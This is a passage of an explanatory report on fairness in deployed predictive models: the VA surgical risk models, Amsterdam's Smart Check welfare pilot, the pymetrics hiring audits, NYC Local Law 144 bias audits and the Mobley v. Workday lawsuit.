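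Davis and colleagues followed models for longer and found less stability. Using records of 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals, they trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, and checked them every quarter until 2023. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell faster for Black patients than for white ones. All three models were more accurate for women than for men from the start, and this gap grew. However, the gap between the sexes in how well predicted risks matched actual rates narrowed in the pneumonia model, so whether that model had become fairer depended on the measure.

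Models are usually updated when their overall performance drops, but here the updates improved overall performance more than fairness. They returned the accuracy gap between men and women almost to its original size in the readmission model, reduced its growth in the mortality model, and did not improve it in the pneumonia model. They also reversed some of the convergence in the pneumonia model's predicted risks, because the correction helped men more. Men had about ten times as many operations as women in these data, so an update aimed at overall performance will mostly be fitted to men.

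### Amsterdam's attempt to do everything right

Few companies publish what happened to a model's fairness after launch. The best-documented case is a public welfare system in Amsterdam, where the city did something close to that. It gave journalists several versions of the model, called Smart Check, and ran the journalists' tests on confidential city data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis. The main story, by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the newspaper Trouw, is available as Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

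The city had reason to be careful because a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Smart Check had the narrower task of deciding which new welfare applications to investigate, which caseworkers did by hand. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and save €2.4 million a year.

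The developers chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, objected. The city responded by dropping some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everyone was disproportionate.

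### Choosing a measure and correcting the model

The city decided that mistaken investigations should burden groups equally. It measured this as the share of all people in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much depended on this choice.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
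| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest a bias against foreigners and the last a bias against the Dutch. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. Because these rates differ so much, no imperfect model could give both groups equal results in every row. The rates are open to doubt, since the city admitted that its staff relied partly on subjective judgement to decide which cases deserved investigation.

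The first realistic test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reviewed the cases that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city also examined its caseworkers and found that their mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals.

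To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, giving less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to those who hadn't. They did the reverse for Western applicants. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group, and it seemed about 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody was trying to correct, got wider.

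### What happened in the pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model over about three months. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people for investigation than before and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

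There were too many investigations because a cut-off that suited the training cases was too low for recipients as a whole. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, because caseworkers had already picked them out as suspicious, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all recipients. Lighthouse Reports points out that raising the cut-off would have solved this problem.

Nobody has explained the reversal. The original bias against foreigners may have been smaller among the new applicants, which would have made a correction sized for the earlier ones too large. That wouldn't explain the change between men and women, because the city hadn't corrected for sex.

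Chance may also have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 15% of 800 men and 18.3% of 800 women, the women's rate would have been 22% higher, but two groups with the same underlying rate would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time. The actual shares may have been different, and a second reversal, by nationality, makes chance a less convincing explanation for the whole pattern. Still, the pilot was small for its purpose.

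Being able to read the model didn't help the city foresee any of this. An official could see how much each of the 15 inputs counted, but not which people the model would wrongly flag the following summer. Openness helped more, because it let outsiders confirm the city's findings and discover the effect on parents. But Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, doesn't mention what the pilot found. It lists the system as out of use, yet still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and picks cases better than staff.

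### Was the city right to stop?

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, argues that stopping the pilot was also a choice, because it sent applicants back to caseworkers whose mistakes the city already knew were uneven. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold software to a higher standard than staff, whose bias nobody had systematically tried to correct. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

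Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks more testing would have missed the point. Results could be equal for migrants and for women but still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular districts, and each further division leaves fewer people to measure. He also doubts that a government should judge citizens by patterns in other people's past behaviour, and suggests building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the caseworkers discriminate. She and other advocates would rather the city had dealt with rising living costs and burdensome paperwork.

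Berkers's argument would be stronger if the pilot had shown that the model was fairer than the caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot couldn't show this because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left nothing to compare it with. Running both on the same applications would have shown whether the model was fairer. But fairness wasn't the only reason to stop. The model was meant to spare people needless investigations, and it was causing more of them. A longer pilot also couldn't have answered De Zwart's objection to profiling, which would apply even to a model that passed every test.

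### What a robustness test can promise

Amsterdam's first test used real applications, recent data and a sensible measure of fairness, but its result was out of date about a year later. This is a reason to repeat such tests and to state exactly what each one covers.

Many developers still check only accuracy, although the X-ray models showed that good accuracy at a new hospital is poor evidence of fairness there. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of AI that reads pregnancy scans. In 27, researchers tested their model at an outside centre, where accuracy typically fell by about six percentage points. Only 11 studies compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found accuracy gaps of more than five points by weight, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy.

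A company can simulate some population changes before launch without collecting new data. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) reweights existing records so that each group makes up a different share of the population, then measures fairness again. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it assumes that women in the new city resemble women in the old one. The Stanford model failed in Boston because its errors changed within each group, which reweighting group shares does not simulate.

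Sample size limits what a single test can show. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) repeatedly drew 1,000 records from the HELOC dataset, trained a model on each sample, and found that measured fairness varied widely. It recommends calculating the worst fairness gap that could arise in any population reasonably close to the sample. In its experiments, this figure usually exceeded the true gap. A cautious lender might prefer this estimate to the result of a single test, but someone must still decide how different a "reasonably close" population can be.

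A company can therefore promise only that its model's accuracy and the gap between groups stayed within stated limits under the changes it tested, such as a move from Ohio to Texas or five more years of use. In a state it hasn't tested, it needs to collect local results by group from the first weeks of use, and someone must have the power to switch the model off if those results are bad.

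## A hiring vendor that tested for bias, and four million applications

Pymetrics, a US company that screens job applicants for large employers, said it checked its models' results by group every year and replaced any model that failed. It also corrected models for bias before release, published some of its testing code and results, and paid university researchers to audit its software. Few hiring companies have been as open, so pymetrics is a good test of how much a company can achieve by checking and disclosing its own results.

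### How pymetrics corrected its models

Applicants played at least twelve short online games from psychology experiments. A balloon-popping game, for example, measured how willing they were to take risks. In *Q&A*, Smith (2026) interviewed Sarah Bana, a Chapman University researcher who later studied the company. Bana points out that people often miss out on jobs because of what their résumé includes or lacks, and that games should in principle remove that barrier.

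Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe how pymetrics built a model for each client:

1. The employer chose 50 to 100 of its best performers in the job, and they played the games.
2. Pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of past players, to stand in for the likely applicants.
3. Software learned which behaviour in the games distinguished the best performers from the comparison group. It did not receive anyone's race or sex.
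4. Pymetrics ran the model on a test group of more than 10,000 other past players who had given their race and sex, and calculated the impact ratios.
5. If a ratio fell below 0.8, the company tried other combinations of game measurements. If none passed, it asked the employer to reconsider whom it had chosen as its best performers, or gave up on the model.

Like the automated searches that worked for lenders, this process measured the gap in the finished model. Its weakness was that the people in the test group had applied for other jobs. A model could show no gap among them and still produce one among the applicants for a particular job. A pymetrics whitepaper (2023) compares an AI audit to the safety tests a new car goes through before anyone drives it. The comparison fits this weakness too, because those tests don't show how the car will perform on every road.

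### What the auditors examined

A team from Northeastern University audited pymetrics' software in the summer of 2020. They read the source code and the working files for seven completed models, though they had the full data for only one. The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. The auditors also tried to get a biased model through the software's checks with made-up employee data, but failed. A careless employee could still have released an untested model, but pymetrics required a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.

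Some players skipped games, and pymetrics filled in the missing results with the median for all players. Missing results were more common in some racial groups than in others, so using the median could have distorted the bias test. The auditors tried other ways of filling the gaps, and the impact ratios barely changed.

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to stated limits. The auditors had agreed beforehand not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and gender, such as Black women. They did not investigate whether the games measured anything useful for a job. They also could not directly check whether the test group resembled real applicants. They considered the company's yearly checks a reasonable safeguard against a mismatch, but they did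 not audit those checks.

Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, paid in full before the company saw the findings, and the auditors published the contract and budget. These terms made it hard for the company to buy a favourable verdict, but it still had a say in which questions the auditors asked. It also had them remove a section on model training from the public report to protect trade secrets. Four of its employees co-authored the academic paper, although the auditors state that the company did not alter their methods or results.

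### Testing each job separately

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of what happened to 4,197,168 real applications, submitted by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The software recommended about 58% of applicants for a typical position. A human was unlikely to consider the rest, because positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average.

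Pymetrics' own researchers had pooled the applications to all positions and found that no group failed the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled theirs. They then tested each position separately, because US guidelines apply the rule to each job, and left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had given their race.

A position counted against a group only if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to put down to chance. The test for chance was

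*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[ *p* (1 − *p*) (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ]

Here *s*₁ is the recommendation rate of the most successful group, *s*₂ is the rate of the group in question, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the rate for both groups combined. A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if *z* is 1.96 or more. Suppose a model recommends 60% of 400 white applicants and 45% of 60 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.75, and the gap is significant because *z* is 2.2. With the same rates but only 40 Black applicants, *z* is 1.8 and the gap is not significant.

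Running this test on hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms even if every model is fair. The researchers therefore used the *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*. It ranks the results from the least likely to be chance to the most likely, and compares each result's probability with

0.05 × rank ÷ number of tests

The last result to fall below its limit counts, along with every result ranked before it. This should keep false alarms to about one in twenty of the gaps that count. The correction is strict when few positions show clear gaps. The example with 60 Black applicants has a probability of about 0.028, so among 772 positions it would count only if more than half showed gaps at least as clear.

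| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Failed before correction | Failed after correction | Share of group's applications that went to failing positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
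| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

If the models for the failing positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, they would have recommended 11,513 more of the 39,986 applications from Black candidates, a difference of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants the difference was 25 points. Failures for Black applicants were relatively common in computing and mathematical jobs (8 of 48 positions) and rare in sales (2 of 64). Fewer than a quarter of the failing positions accounted for 80% of the affected applications from Black candidates, so pymetrics could have removed most of the problem by fixing a small number of models.

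Only 17 positions failed for women and one for men. But when the researchers split applicants by both race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications had gone to positions that failed for Black women. The increase from 26% may come partly from the method, because comparing more groups tends to raise the success rate of the top group, which is the standard for the others. Auditors still have good reason to examine such combinations, which the 2020 audit had excluded.

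Nobody yet knows why the models favoured some groups, according to Stanford University (2026). Bana suspects that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. A person living in poverty, for example, may reasonably take fewer risks in a game about popping balloons. Bana also suspects that many of the employees the models learned to imitate came from workforces with little diversity. Explaining an individual score would not have revealed either problem, because an explanation such as "low appetite for risk" sounds like a fact about the applicant.

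### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose groups A and B each send 500 applications for warehouse jobs and 500 for finance jobs.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 300 of 500 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.67 |
| Both together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 1.00 |

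The finance model fails the four-fifths rule for group A and the warehouse model fails it for group B, but the pooled result looks perfect. A group A applicant for a finance job doesn't benefit from group A's higher selection rate in warehouse jobs.

Bana says the real data roughly followed this pattern. But only four positions failed for white applicants, so large gaps against them were rare. Dilution probably explains more of the difference. Closing the gaps in the 82 positions that failed for Black applicants would have raised Black applicants' overall recommendation rate from 52.5% to about 60%, slightly above the white rate. Those positions can therefore account for the whole pooled gap, which looked small because the other 690 positions had smaller gaps or none.

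The study also gives a ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants, which is lower than the pooled ratio of 0.90 and appears to be an average of the ratios in individual positions. In the example, each group has a ratio of 0.67 in one job and 1 in the other, which averages about 0.83 even though the groups do equally well overall. By the same method, white applicants have a ratio of 0.962 despite having the highest pooled rate. The average is useful for detecting gaps within positions, but it overstates how far one group is behind another overall.

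### Rejection by every employer

Each applicant had one anonymous ID, so the researchers could follow people from one employer to another. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the four decisions had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.418⁴, or 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any, compared with about 0.02% by the same calculation. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate, and also found more people rejected from every position than would be expected by chance. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure represents about 20 people.

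An applicant's outcomes at different employers were linked partly because pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days. One poor performance could therefore affect applications to every employer that used the company. Some employers also shared a model, so an applicant rejected by one was certain to be rejected by the other. There were 42 shared models, but few people applied to two companies that used the same one, so most of the pattern came from different models that produced similar outcomes.

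An employer could not have found this in its own records. Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, about one in 10,000 people who apply to all ten will be rejected by all of them. If the employers all use the same model, 40% will be. In both cases, each employer sees only its own 40% rejection rate. Comparing racial groups would not expose the problem either, because the people every employer rejects may have no protected characteristic in common.

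The researchers looked for the same pattern in a study by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Complete rejections in that study were about as common as chance predicts. The comparison is limited because Kline and colleagues made their applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so ten recruiters working separately would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. Some of the agreement between pymetrics' models may therefore have been justified, but the data contain no measure of ability, so the researchers can't tell how much.

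The researchers then asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. They got results for 939 people, and at least 52 models recommended each of them. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) uses the word "blackball" for the effect, which sounds too absolute given these results. But nobody applies for every job, and when the simulation limited people to models that had assessed applicants with overlapping interests, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%. They would have needed ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

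### What the records leave open

About 60% of applicants did not give their race. In 2020, pymetrics had told its auditors that more than 75% of players answered its questions about race and sex. The figures may be compatible, because employers could decide whether pymetrics asked those questions. An employer that didn't let pymetrics ask, and didn't collect the answers itself, could not directly check its model for a racial gap. Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data made them undercount the affected applications. The totals probably are too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who gave their race played differently from those who didn't.

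The study also applies a US standard to worldwide data. Only 16% of applicants gave the US as their country, more than half gave none, and the most common city was London. US law may therefore not have covered some of the failing positions. The study did not examine whether the game scores predicted job performance, which would matter to an employer's legal defence. The 2020 auditors had seen a confidential presentation on this question and urged pymetrics to publish its results.

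The findings also raise doubts about the company's yearly checks, although the study did not examine them. Pymetrics may have replaced some of the failing models after a check. Others could have passed because many of the 555 models served more than one of the 1,746 positions. A check that combined all of a model's applicants would have hidden a gap in one job, just as pooling applicants across the whole company did.

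Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment, and Marketplace's *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* (2026) reports that its journalists could not reach pymetrics. The data agreement entitled pymetrics to see negative findings early and to have any repairs described in the paper, but the paper describes none. The data end in 2022, so they can't show how the current product performs.

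### Following candidates through a public agency

The pymetrics records begin when an applicant finishes the games and end with a recommendation. In August 2026, Galdón-Clavell's *Applied and Filtered* reported on a longer stretch of the hiring process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service. Its audit covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022.

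The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the service assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, and receives a list of matching profiles. The analyst then chooses a shortlist and sends it to the employer, which makes the final decision.

Overall, women and men seemed to do equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The shortlists for particular kinds of job were less equal between women and men.

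| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

The audit also found no candidates aged 55 or over, although people in that age group make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Someone may have removed them from the dataset, or the service may have failed to reach them. An impact ratio can't detect this absence, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the candidates with official statistics on the city's workforce.

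The audit can't identify what caused the gaps. The data do not include candidates' skills or experience, which might explain part of the difference in full-time jobs. Neither the auditor nor the service had access to TalentClue's matching rules. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, or which profiles the platform left out. The service also did not systematically find out whom employers hired, so even the reassuring overall result is uncertain. A log of the analysts' searches would have taken little effort to keep and could have shown whether they were filtering out women.

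### What independent access added

Pymetrics' voluntary disclosures appear to have been accurate. The 2026 study confirmed its pooled results, and nobody has contradicted the auditors' reading of its code. But the company chose to pool its results, and its auditors agreed to accept its definition of fairness. Bommasani and colleagues had the individual records, so they could choose their own questions. They could also link applicants across employers, which no pymetrics client could do.

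Under the researchers' contract, Pymetrics had 30 days to review a paper before publication and could remove confidential information, but it could not block the findings. But either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the researchers could not share the data and had to delete it when the agreement expired at the end of 2025. Other researchers who want to check the results will have to ask the company for access.

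Researchers who ask other hiring vendors for data may be refused. Pymetrics let outsiders examine its records and got headlines about racial bias, while competitors that kept their records private did not. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their paper may discourage other companies from sharing data, and suggest that lawmakers consider requiring access. They point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to give researchers access to data. A similar rule for hiring vendors would remove the disadvantage of being the only company to cooperate, though it would also need to protect applicants' privacy.

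Employers can get some of this information without a new law by refusing to buy a screening tool unless the vendor reports results for each position, and by testing the tool on their own applicants. Bana recommends regularly letting a random sample of applicants through the first stage, whatever their scores, and seeing how they do. An employer that tracked the job performance of those it hired from this sample could learn whether the games predict good work, and whether they reject capable people from one group more often than from another.

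## Public bias audits and lawsuits over hiring software

Pymetrics voluntarily let outside researchers examine its records. New York City has tried to get similar information through a law that, since July 2023, has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of some hiring software. Lawsuits can also uncover such information, because each side can demand relevant records from the other before trial. Rejected applicants have sued the software company Workday for discrimination, and other applicants have sued another vendor, Eightfold AI, over scores they never saw.

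### What New York City requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses statistics or AI to produce a simple output about a candidate, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. Employers may use this software to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law exempts software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't applied for a job.

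The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, it does so if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this definition. For example, the law applies if a score counts for 40% of a decision and an interview and a work sample count for 30% each. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the interview's to 40%, the same software is exempt.

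For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The audit must cover 23 groups, made up of the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, but it does not have to cover age or disability. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

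The employer must post a summary on its website with the rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice of the tool's use and of the qualifications or characteristics it will assess. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one or tell them their scores.

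Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits. One of the city's example audits shows a "culture fit" tool that scores 75% of Hispanic men above the median but only 25% of Asian women, an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that table, keep using the tool and still comply with the law, although other laws against discrimination would apply. Vendors have no duties under Local Law 144. The fine for using an unaudited tool is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation.

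### Few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt or sent their notices by email. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York.

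Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audit results. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. A published ratio below 0.8 would be useful evidence for the person suing. Some auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also describe an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the researchers don't know why.

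A longer search had similar results. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues looked for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 employers and vendors, covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies had published an audit.

### What the audits contain

At first sight, the two studies disagree about the results. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 out of 386, whereas Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53% of audits. But a full audit contains 23 ratios. If low ratios were scattered at random at the rate in the first study, the share of audits with at least one would be

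1 − (1 − 9/386)²³ ≈ 42%

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from counting audits instead of ratios. Neither figure shows how often hiring software discriminates, because small groups often produce low ratios by chance and employers with bad results may have kept them private.

Missing data make even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the calculations leave those people out. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *x* applicants have no recorded race, and all of them might belong to one group, that group's true selection rate lies between

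selected ÷ (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

Another of the city's example audits shows how wide this range can be. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, and information was missing for 250 people. The table assumes that the race of all 250 was unknown and keeps the white selection rate at 51.7%. The last two rows also assume that Black applicants make up the same share of the 250 as of everyone else.

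| Assumption about the 250 people | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| All Black, none selected | 26.6% | 0.51 |
| All Black, all selected | 65.6% | 1.27 |
| 38 Black, none selected | 39.7% | 0.77 |
| 38 Black, all selected | 48.6% | 0.94 |

The second and third rows show extreme cases, but the ratio can be below 0.8 even under the milder assumption. In the real audits, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of ratios could be below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one.

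Using the median causes a different problem, because employers rarely interview half of their applicants. Suppose 1,000 people from each of groups A and B apply, each group's scores follow a bell curve, and A's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher. About 550 people from A and 450 from B score above the median, so the audit correctly reports a ratio of 0.82. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, about 122 come from A and 78 from B, so the ratio at the cut-off it actually uses is 0.64.

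The rules let auditors use invented "test data" when there are too few records of real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In one case the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, so they can't show how the tool treats people.

An employer may also rely on data pooled from several companies if it contributes its own data or has never used the tool. Pooling can hide gaps in single jobs, as it did at pymetrics. It also makes it hard to tell how much of an audit describes the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, for example, posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to repeat results from the same analyses.

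### What the auditors were given

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts about the law's first months. Impact ratios are easy to calculate, but auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. Employers hire the auditor, while vendors often hold the data and have no duty to cooperate. One auditor described the vendor as an adversary, and others said non-disclosure agreements between employers and vendors blocked access.

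Some employers had never recorded applicants' race or sex and believed this made bias impossible. One had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women. The rules forbid auditors to estimate race or sex from names, but interviewees said some auditors still did. The ban prevents errors but may not make audits more accurate. Researchers who study lending often have to estimate race, and an estimate with a stated margin of error would usually be better evidence than randomly generated scores.

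Auditors also have a lot of freedom. One said that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the records that gave "stellar results". Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules let auditors decide how to access a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. For example, an employer may exclude some time periods from the data as long as it discloses this.

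### Enforcement before and after the Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints to find violations. It asks people who complain to give the tool's name and type, but an applicant who never received a notice is unlikely to know either. By September 2024 the department had received no complaints, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

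In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city staff found one problem in the 32 cases they reviewed, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17. The city's helpline also misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls. These findings suggest that a lack of complaints was poor evidence of compliance.

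The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement, but WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies, also expects it. Its *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff, a new data division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale tells companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

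More staff can check more websites, but the exemption for tools that aren't the main factor in a decision makes violations hard to prove. An investigator has to find out how much weight recruiters gave a score, which the recruiters may not have recorded. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a broader study of how such tools affect employees.

Illinois has addressed the lack of a duty to act on results. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has prohibited uses that discriminate (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

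### What the law's defenders can say

Most of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed liked the law's aim, though they thought it worked badly. One compared it to a first pancake, which always turns out badly but has to come before the better ones. Another said the audits had led clients to describe their AI systems in a single document and discuss them more widely among staff.

Publishing audits has also let outsiders check the auditors. Gerchick and colleagues turned the 116 audits into a public dataset that can be used to compare tools, auditors and years. They could find the random scores and repeated results only because employers had posted the audits. The audit firm Eticas used published audits to develop its own testing software. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) offer lessons for other cities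 and states.

These benefits have gone mostly to researchers and lawmakers. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from the available evidence whether the law has reduced discrimination. Columbia News Service reported that some employers responded by giving up the software. That helps applicants only if the recruiters who replace it are fairer, and no law requires employers to audit recruiters' choices.

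Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to send every audit to the regulator, which would keep a public archive. Employers then couldn't hide a bad result by deleting it. The requirement would miss employers that consider themselves exempt, unless they also had to report which tools they use and why they think the law doesn't cover them.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

New York's audits don't cover age discrimination, the central claim against Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its AI tools screened out applicants because of their age, race and disability, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. Nobody has proved that Workday discriminated. In its main rulings so far, the court has decided only which claims can go ahead and who can join them.

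Mobley argues that Workday is liable even though other companies rejected him, because it acted as those employers' "agent" when its software screened their applicants. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the federal court in northern California refused to dismiss the case in July 2024. If the argument succeeds at trial, vendors will have a legal reason to test their own products, which Local Law 144 does not give them.

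The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, filed a brief supporting Mobley, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The brief cited guidance on AI in hiring that the agency has since deleted. The federal retreat from disparate impact limits what agencies will do, but it doesn't stop Mobley from pursuing his lawsuit.

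On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to invite other people to join the age claim. The group covers applicants aged 40 or over whom employers rejected through Workday's platform, and it may include millions of people. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, the court reasoned that Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, and that whether this system disadvantaged people over 40 was a question common to the whole group.

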